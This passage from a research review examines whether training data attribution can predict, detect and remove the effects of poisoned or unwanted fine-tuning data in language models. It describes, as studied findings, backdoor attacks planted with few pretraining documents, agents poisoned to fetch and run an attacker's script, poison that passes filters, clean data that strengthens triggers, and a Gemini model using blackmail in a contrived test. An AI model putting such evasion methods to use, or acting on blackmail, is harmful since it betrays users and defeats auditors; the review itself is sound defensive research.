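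A language model may not be able to forecast the effects of fine-tuning even if it reads all of the training text. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that tracing a behaviour to its source becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

In an extreme example, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' stated favourite animal by training them on lists of random numbers and leaving certain numbers out of the loss (*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*). The numbers that worked differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order. Nothing about the numbers themselves would lead a reader to expect a preference for, say, elephants. These preliminary results suggest that a forecaster would sometimes need information from the particular model, such as its gradients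 or activations.

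## Can these predictions find poisoned training data?

An attacker wants poisoned training data to pass inspection, and may need very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish might need more poisoned documents.

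Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but a backdoor can survive the later stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the finished agents sometimes downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server.

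The most striking result is a success rate of 92.7%, but Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. The rate for a single response could be anywhere from about 8%, if every prompt were equally vulnerable, to 92.7%, if most prompts always worked and the rest never did. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who gets many attempts, but a high rate doesn't mean that the agent nearly always obeyed the trigger. The figure also applies only to the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, and to a trigger that can occur in ordinary use. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%.

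The poisoned agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean agents on tests of general ability, so ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the backdoor.

### Poison that looks harmless

A training example is poisonous if it has a harmful effect on the model, even if its text looks innocent. Training data attribution estimates the effects of training examples on the model, so in principle it could catch poison that human readers and keyword filters miss.

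Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created a difficult test of this kind in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to ordinary instructions. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. Next, they had a language model that had been told about the attack rate each remaining answer three times, and deleted any in which it detected even the slightest favour towards the target. The answers left after this filtering included temperature conversions and grammar exercises.

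Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. After training on 20,000 answers from the Reagan dataset, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourites. The figure for the Catholicism dataset was 12%. Models trained on clean answers never named either target.

Draganov and colleagues applied 11 defences to the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One defence had another model rewrite every answer. Another used a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison, but it identified which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a post on the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers admit that they don't really know what the poison is. It is not confined to answers related to the target, and it does not lie only in the phrasing.

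This is a good argument for looking at effects, but it also suggests that attribution could be difficult. If a faint pattern across thousands of answers causes the preference, each answer may contribute too little for its score to be distinguishable from noise. Most of the datasets were also entirely poisoned, whereas a real attacker would usually control only part of the data.

### Tracing a known behaviour

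Attribution is easiest to use when an auditor has already seen the bad behaviour. Suppose an agent runs a malicious command whenever a certain file path appears. The auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to that command when the path is present, estimate each training example's effect on that probability, and read the examples estimated to raise it most. This requires knowing both the trigger and the response.

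An early study, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), needed less information. It used datamodels to isolate poisoned images in the training sets of image classifiers, assuming that the attacker had used some visual pattern to force a particular answer, but not that the auditor knew which pattern. In one example, the researchers added a small red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled those images as a single class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

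Their method treats a trigger as one more feature of the images, like ears or grass, and asks how strongly each feature affects the model. Let g(k) be the average margin on images that have a feature when k training images have it too. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the benefit of one more training image with the feature. For a successful backdoor, this should be large. Each poisoned image then raises the margin on the others, so datamodels should give poisoned images large weights for one another. The algorithm looks for the strongest feature in the dataset and flags the images that contain it. Khaddaj and colleagues report that a faster approximation worked against a range of standard attacks.

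"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" argues convincingly that no detector can separate a backdoor's trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the attack or the clean data. In one example, pasting hats onto training pictures of cats created a backdoor that made a classifier more likely to predict "cat" for any picture with a hat. The labels were correct, and a cat in a hat is a legitimate training image. Tennis balls act as a natural backdoor in ImageNet, a large image collection, even though nobody tampered with it.

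Their own assumption is less plausible for a large language model, where many ordinary features, such as the language of a text, probably have stronger effects than a backdoor. The method also takes a lot of compute. At the 17 seconds per model that Ilyas and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, 100,000 models would take about 470 GPU-hours. Like the LDS, it relies on random halves of the data, so it would have trouble with poison so plentiful that half of it has the same effect as all of it.

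### The DATE-LM results

Methods that need only one trained model are much more practical for language models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in their *DATE-LM* benchmark by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Each method ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on a reference set of other unsafe examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the hidden unsafe examples rank above the harmless ones and below about 0.01 for a random ranking.

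In a harder version, the researchers added safe examples that resemble unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over several sources of unsafe data.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations (8-billion-parameter model) | 0.989 | 0.585 |
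| Similarity of gradients (8-billion-parameter model) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data (8-billion-parameter model) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC influence functions (1-billion-parameter Llama model) | 0.609 | 0.334 |

All of these scores are far better than chance. But the gradient methods did worse than the two classifiers, which use only the text, and the look-alikes lowered the gradient methods' scores much more. These methods often ranked refusals of toxic requests among the most suspicious examples. An accurate predictor of effects should not do this, because training on refusals ought to make the model refuse more. Their rankings must partly reflect resemblance, such as a shared topic, rather than the direction in which an example would change the model's behavior.

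The comparison favours the classifiers because the unsafe examples were openly toxic or harmful, which is what safety classifiers learn to recognize. They would find very little of this in the Phantom Transfer data. DATE-LM shows that some popular attribution methods are poor at finding visible harm, but it doesn't test whether they can find a hidden backdoor. It also doesn't include MAGIC, which predicts the results of retraining much more accurately.

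Another DATE-LM test is a little closer to disguised poison. Jiao and colleagues changed names in factual training texts, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that matching words no longer revealed a fact's source. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, keyword search found 24% of the relevant texts in its top 50 results, compared with 58% for comparing gradients and 55% for comparing activations. Most of the improvement over keyword search therefore didn't require gradients.

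### Searching without a known behaviour

DATE-LM supplies examples of the harm to look for, but an auditor screening a new dataset usually has no such examples and no known bad behaviour to trace.

In November 2026, Rosser and colleagues introduced GradDiff, an unsupervised method intended to identify a planted trait without a description of it. They tested it on the Phantom Transfer datasets, where each poisoned answer can be paired with a clean one that the same teacher model wrote for the same prompt, but without the instruction to favour the target. That instruction is the only deliberate difference between the two sets, so comparing them should reveal the poison.

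As its name suggests, GradDiff makes this comparison using gradients instead of activations, which also record much that training would leave unchanged. The method reports internal features with short labels that people can read. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the research, the labels for the four datasets were:

| Planted preference | What GradDiff's labels described |
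| --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | British spelling |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
| Ronald Reagan | US politics |
| Stalin | Soviet history |

ActDiff, a related method, gave labels that were less obviously connected to the targets. GradDiff's result is impressive because the filtering had removed the explicit references that a reader would use to make the same connection.

An auditor would still need to turn each label into a test and find out how often similar labels appear when both datasets are clean. "US politics" is too broad to identify Reagan, let alone to predict that the trained model will name him as its favourite leader. British spelling could simply mean that a British writer wrote the answers.

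The need for clean twins is a bigger limitation. With a real dataset, an auditor could ask a trusted model to answer the same prompts, but the two sets would then differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as in any poison, and GradDiff might report those differences instead. According to Barlark, the researchers describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test and warn that their methods were slow and expensive and may be difficult to use on frontier models. GradDiff's success on these datasets shows that gradients can contain readable traces of a hidden trait, but not yet that an auditor could find an unknown attack in an ordinary dataset.

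### Homeopathic learning

The methods so far look for examples that are harmful on their own. But the poisoned examples of cheating on coding tasks had little effect until they were diluted with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report the same effect in several other settings. They named it after homeopathy, a pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy is believed to make it stronger.

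In their clearest experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words, and a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them never answered in German. They then mixed these examples with 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for requests with no name. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

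They found the same pattern with three other kinds of data:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison only | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists from a model told to answer in German, with the name Michael | Number lists from the ordinary model, with other names or none | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete 19th-century bird names, with the name Michael | Modern bird names, with other names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
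| Cheating on small tasks, with a prompt that asks only for a pass from the grading script | Honest answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary prompt | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Digits 0 to 4 without the patch, correctly labelled | Reads 5, 6, 8 or 9 with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The rise in misaligned answers is the smallest of the four but the most relevant to safety. The rate before fine-tuning was 4.3%. Every training set in this experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture with 20% poison contained only about 194 examples of cheating. Replacing four-fifths of the cheating with honest work more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers under the cheating prompt. A similar prompt that didn't describe cheating and never appeared in training also raised the rate from 5.0% to 9.5%. These figures come from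 each run's worst point during training, so they may somewhat overstate the rate in a finished model.

More training does not explain the German result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples, the rate of German was zero with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison and zero with only poison.

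The clean data has to provide a contrast. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, general instructions from a common dataset still raised misalignment to 9.7%, but with mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than after training on the poison alone. The model also needs a trigger. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

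### Why clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression to model their explanation that clean examples separate the trigger from the task. In the German experiment, the task is continuing a list of numbers and the trigger is the name Michael. Poisoned examples contain both, and clean ones contain only the task.

Let t be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task and g the share that it attributes to the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples, which push t + g towards 1, and n_c clean ones, which push t towards 0. A penalty also keeps both close to 0, because fine-tuning tends to change a model no more than it has to. If the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the trait, fitting the regression amounts to minimizing

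n_p · (1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c) · t² + c · g²

Here a and c are the strengths of the penalty on t and g. The task affects the whole request and answer, while the trigger is a single name, so the model can produce the trait with a smaller adjustment if it relies on the task. This makes a much smaller than c. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Ordinary conversations don't involve continuing lists of numbers, so t has no effect in them. When the name appears in an ordinary conversation, the model shows a share g of the trait. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500.

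| Clean examples | Share attributed to the task (t) | Share attributed to the trigger (g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

With no clean data, the model learns to associate number lists with German, which has no visible effect in conversation. As the clean lists break that association, the model comes to associate the name with German instead. The last row is close to the measured 72%, but this is not independent evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate it.

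The formula explains several of the other results. For clean data that only partly resembles the poison, Clarke and colleagues multiply n_c by a similarity q between 0 and 1, so unrelated data, with q = 0, has no effect. The value of g cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so there must also be enough poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the limit is about 6%.

The regression is only a rough account. It predicts that poison alone will never do much, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also leaves out the training algorithm, even though the number lists produced no German at all with the simplest one. The language experiments used two small models, nearly always with low-rank fine-tuning, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of a large model.

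### Why an example has no fixed score

Suppose a supplier sells the 5,000 poisoned number lists. A careful developer might fine-tune a model on them alone, find that it never answers in German, and approve them. Clean lists from a second supplier would pass the same test. A predictor that assumes additivity would add two effects of zero and predict no effect from the mixture, but a model trained on the mixture answers in German 72% of the time when the trigger is present. Scoring an example in isolation therefore can't establish whether it is safe.

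A high score can also mislead an auditor. In the mixture, the clean lists help create the backdoor, which would not form if they were left out of training. An accurate attribution method could therefore give these harmless lists high scores, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that they are poisoned.

A predictor has to estimate how particular poisoned and clean examples interact, because no simple rule about proportions predicts the effect of poison. Souly and colleagues found that the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In Phantom Transfer, it depended on the percentage, so 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000 (both 40%). In the German experiment, the effect rose and then fell as the percentage of poison increased.

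Auditors can do better by testing the mixture the developer plans to use. For a finished run, a metagradient takes the rest of the data into account, although the auditor still needs to know which output to examine. Developers could also remove features that identify the source of each example, such as templates or tags, before combining datasets. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it as a defence. Their result with the names removed is encouraging, but in that test they knew which feature was the trigger.

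Even an accurate prediction for the whole fine-tuning mixture can miss what happens in later training stages. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned SFT data to teach models to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After SFT, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. But the tool could always return correct answers, so the models earned more reward when they used it. Clean reinforcement learning therefore raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on a separate evaluation.

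A forecast that SFT would have almost no effect would have been correct, but a developer who relied on it would still have ended up with a compromised model. Zhang also had language models audit the data, but only 4.5% of what they flagged was poisoned, even after repeated improvements to their instructions. Zhang recommends monitoring the model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning.

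## Does removing the flagged examples change the behaviour?

Most unwanted behaviours come from ordinary training data rather than an attack. A developer fine-tunes a model, finds that it has become too flattering or too compliant, and looks for the examples responsible. The obvious remedy is to rank the examples with an attribution method, delete the highest-ranked ones and retrain. To learn whether the ranking helped, the developer also has to train a model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed and compare the two.

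Rosser and Lee ran this test on seven chatbot behaviours in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). For most of them, deleting the flagged examples did no better than deleting random ones.

### The Olmo filtering study

The experiment started from Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. A full SFT run was too expensive to repeat many times, so the researchers used low-rank fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. They chose seven behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models:

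- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal positions
- leaning towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions and had a language model score the answers. They then ranked the training examples in four main ways. The first used a language model to judge how much each example might encourage the behaviour. The second used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to look for signs of the behaviour in each example. The third compared how SFT had changed the model's activations on each example with how it had changed them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth used EK-FAC, the approximate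 influence function.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples under each ranking and retrained from the same checkpoint. Refusal fell, most of all when the probe or the language-model judge ranked the examples. For the other six behaviours, the rankings generally did no better than random removal, and removing 25% did not help much. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely become an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on every behaviour.

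The small training run is a limitation. On a separate test of whether the model gave usable answers in the role of an assistant, the fine-tuned model scored above zero 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3 model. A model trained with full SFT might respond differently to filtering.

### "Your feelings are valid"

About 50 of the 25,000 training examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Each filter removed 2,500 examples, but the retrained models told distressed users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

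The filters may have missed some of the 50. For instance, the judge's instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference to the user. Deleting every match for a keyword search would have been a useful check. But missed examples can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour also appeared, less strongly, when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone.

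The model may have learned the phrase before SFT. Its mid-training data included Tülu 3, an older fine-tuning collection that Ai2 reused for Olmo 3's SFT data. When the researchers started from the checkpoint before mid-training, removing 10% of the examples reduced the behaviour somewhat more.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the mid-trained model already contains various assistant characters with most of these habits, and that almost any chat data brings them out. They tested this by making the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", as it often does anyway, and separately by looking only at usable answers it gave in the role of an assistant. For some behaviours, these adjustments completely closed the gap with the fine-tuned model. But the "Okay," opening did not increase refusals, and a reasonable gap remained for validating feelings. SFT therefore seems to have taught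 the model at least part of its habit of validating feelings, and their explanation does not account for why filtering failed to remove it.

### How much redundancy can defeat a filter

The same methods worked much better when the researchers knew that a particular source caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment. Each method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

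| Method of removal | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0.0% |

Random removal halved the risky data but cut the misalignment rate by only a quarter. EK-FAC left fewer risky examples than the activation method but twice as much misalignment, so misalignment depends on more than the number of risky examples left.

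*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied datasets in which every example was bad. After fine-tuning on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, an Olmo 3 model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. If the examples' effects were additive, removing a random 20% of the data should have lowered that to about 36%, but the rate barely changed. Removing the 20% that influence functions ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% ranked lowest raised it to almost 55%.

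The ranking therefore contained real information, and with 12 training runs per condition the result is unlikely to be luck. It was still no use as a remedy, because a developer would have to find and delete more than 95% of the bad advice to prevent the misalignment. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, while 1% produced little.

The rankings also varied between models. The rank correlation between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. By comparison, two runs of the same model with different seeds gave influence scores with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from one model can still help choose examples to remove for another, but Paulo and colleagues found that they generally worked less well than the second model's own scores.

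### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Developers often use an existing model, called the teacher, to write the responses for SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. A follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, considers seven reasons why filtering the SFT data might not remove them:

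- Mild examples of the trait get past the filter, and the model generalizes from them.
- The responses contain hidden traces of the teacher's traits (subliminal learning).
- The model learned about Gemini's character in pretraining, and some SFT data tells it that it is Gemini.
- The remaining data still fits an assistant that has the trait, so the model becomes that assistant.
- The prompts don't cover the relevant situations, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
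- Some prompts cause the trait even when the responses to them are good.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would change it.

The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when summarizing documents from that year. It used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

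They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied only the responses. When they trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it still showed the date confusion and the blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when they used Olmo's original responses or responses from either of two other models, so the responses must have been the main cause of both. Distress depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the responses.

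In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Switching only these cases to Olmo's responses removed the date confusion, and using Gemini's responses for only these cases produced it. But dropping the 734 prompts and using Gemini's responses for the rest left the confusion almost unchanged. Google DeepMind found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 cases that involved role-play.

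The likely reason is that after deletion the model falls back on habits learned from Gemini's other responses, whereas a replacement response shows it what to do instead. The researchers don't know whether the remaining responses contain mild forms of the trait or are merely consistent with a character that has it.

The blackmail result is the weaker of the two. Nearly every change to the mixture altered the blackmail rate, including a change to just 89 prompts. Training on Olmo's responses also made the model slightly less likely to identify the opportunity for blackmail, so some of the improvement may be due to lower ability.

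This experiment also affects how we should judge attribution. If any large enough part of a dataset can cause a trait, removing a few examples does nothing, and an accurate predictor of removal should score each example near zero. A developer who looks only at the order of the scores will still find a "top 10%" to delete. With a prediction of the size of the effect, the developer could have seen that deletion would fail. The filtering studies tested rankings, so they don't show whether any method would have predicted this failure.

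### Subliminal learning as an explanation

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated outputs such as lists of numbers. This would explain why filters fail. If the teacher's ordinary responses contain hidden traces of a trait, deleting the responses that openly show it leaves the traces in the rest.

An experiment cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) suggests that the traces are concentrated in "divergence tokens", the rare points where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher might continue a list with 7 and a cat-loving one with 3. Leaving these tokens out of the loss prevented most of the transfer. Finding them requires other teachers' predictions, which a developer with only the finished dataset usually doesn't have.

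The effect also depends heavily on the training and test setup. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in low-rank fine-tuning, which controls how many parameters are added. Before training, their model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Even at rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9% when the test left out the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training.

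Transfer is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because a steering direction for a trait has some effects that are specific to each model, and the traces in unrelated text come from those effects. For example, steering Olmo towards a trait made it worse at predicting number lists written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

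Hidden traces may play some part, but there is little evidence that they are the main reason filters fail. The student did not simply copy the teacher's traits. It showed less date confusion than the teacher but more blackmail. This is a better reason to doubt subliminal learning than Google DeepMind's, which is that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* points out that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they did in Phantom Transfer, and Olmo's prompts are also broad.

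### Two cases where removal worked

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed what an influence function measures. The usual version starts from a particular output, and the examples it ranks highest often just share words with that output. Concept Influence starts from a direction v in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". In the notation used earlier for influence functions, and leaving aside the sign, the score of example z is

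g_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where g_v is the gradient of how strongly the model's activation points along v. The researchers then simplified this step by step until only v · a(z) was left, the dot product of the direction and the example's own activation. This version, called Vector Filter, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. It needs only the base model, so developers can use it before any training.

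One test of the methods used OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset written by people, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8.

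Vector Filter thus avoided about five-sixths of the increase in evil with no measured loss of ability. However, this was the best result among several methods and dataset sizes, and all the evil scores were low. The simplest method also beat Concept Influence here. In separate tests on emergent misalignment, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data was largely unrelated to the behaviour, as when training on mistaken mathematics made a model more evil. Concept Influence performed much better in such cases.

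Keeping 5% of a dataset is also very different from removing 10%, because it discards 95% of the examples, enough to overcome a lot of redundancy. The developer can do this only if the model can learn everything it needs from the remaining 5%, as it apparently did for this one score.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), had success with a much smaller edit. After DPO, Olmo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request included an instruction about form. One example asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words". The model complied 0% of the time before DPO and 95% of the time after it. The researchers traced the change in four steps:

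1. Find 150 such requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards.
2. Run the earlier model on both answers to each request, subtract the refusal's average activation from the compliant answer's, and average the differences over all 150.
3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtract the rejected response's average activation from the chosen one's.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their direction matches the direction from step 2.

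In most of the top pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways, repeated DPO, and tested the models on 120 requests of the same form from real users.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
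| Remove every pair that involves one of four source models | 84% |

The first result is good evidence that attribution can guide removal. The edit covered only 8% of the data and worked better than edits based on rankings by a language-model judge or the gradient method LESS, except at the smallest number of removals tested, where both alternatives did better. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, against $500 for the judge and $320 for LESS. Filtering did not noticeably harm the model's mathematics or instruction following, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

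The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because removing every pair that involves any of four source models would discard about 37% of the data if all 20 models had contributed equally. Goodfire also tried four ways of choosing the models, each of which picked a different set, and 84% is the best of the four results.

### Rewriting influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deletion with rewriting on the same examples. They wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they ranked 64,000 SFT examples by their predicted effect on this behaviour and selected the top and bottom 1,600 (2.5% of the data each). They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses with stock sentences saying that the model could not answer.

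Deleting or upweighting these examples had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to help rewritten | Examples predicted to hurt rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
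| Olmo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting both groups of influential examples had more effect than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. Rewriting more examples increased the effect, but deleting more did not reliably do so. The models became somewhat more likely to decline questions they could have answered, but their overall accuracy stayed close to the original.

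Improving safety refusals had larger side effects. Rewriting the examples predicted to help raised Olmo 2 7B's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, while deleting them left it at 0.78. But rewriting also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues accept that the method needs refinement before it is suitable for safety.

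These results don't prove that the selected examples caused the original behaviour. Replacing a response with a stock refusal teaches the model something new, and questions that invite a refusal may simply be good examples for teaching it. The original influence scores also estimate the effect of reweighting an example's existing response, so they don't predict how much a new response would change the behaviour. Scores recalculated for the new responses predicted a shift in the right direction, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether its size matched the result of retraining.

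Rewriting training examples can also fail to change the behaviour. Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from their training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The best-supported explanation for why filtering works on some behaviours and not others is that the remaining data can still produce some of them. Training on coding problems alone gave Olmo a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides, and filtering did not remove either. Coding problems alone did not increase refusals, and filtering did reduce those. Adding the flagged refusal examples to the coding data brought refusals back, which is direct evidence that those examples mattered. Similarly, when the bad data was risky financial advice, training on the harmless conversations alone caused no misalignment, and filtering worked once it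 had removed nearly all of the risky advice.

The kind of edit also matters. Replacing Gemini's responses worked where dropping the prompts failed, and swapping preference labels worked better than removing the pairs. The bold-type experiment is a clear exception, so contrary examples help only in some cases.

It is less clear whether unwanted behaviours are easier to remove from DPO data than from SFT data, because none of these studies tested the same behaviour in both. DPO may have an advantage because different preference pairs can train opposite behaviours. Goodfire's lowest-ranked pairs favoured refusal over compliance, so removing the highest-ranked ones could shift the model towards refusal. This is conjecture, and in one case from Goodfire's later work on predictive data debugging, filtering DPO pairs failed because the model had already learned the same habit from the SFT data.

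The idea that fine-tuning brings out an assistant character already present in the model is also unproven. The results of the coding experiment fit it well, but they would also fit a faint signal spread across all the data. A developer doesn't need to settle this before deciding whether to filter. A simple first check is to fine-tune the model on an unrelated part of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with coding problems. If the unwanted behaviour still appears, deleting flagged examples from the rest of the data probably won't remove it.

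## Can the effect of withholding dangerous knowledge or one source's content be predicted?

Specialist knowledge should be easier to withhold than a habit such as validating people's feelings, because a model that has never read about a laboratory technique can't easily work it out from recipes and legal documents. In 2025, two research teams tested this by filtering pretraining data and training language models from scratch on what was left.

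### Filtering text related to weapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents. For the mid-training data, they also tried a less strict filter, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept many of them. This filter removed 4.96% of that data, compared with 9.36% for the keywords alone.

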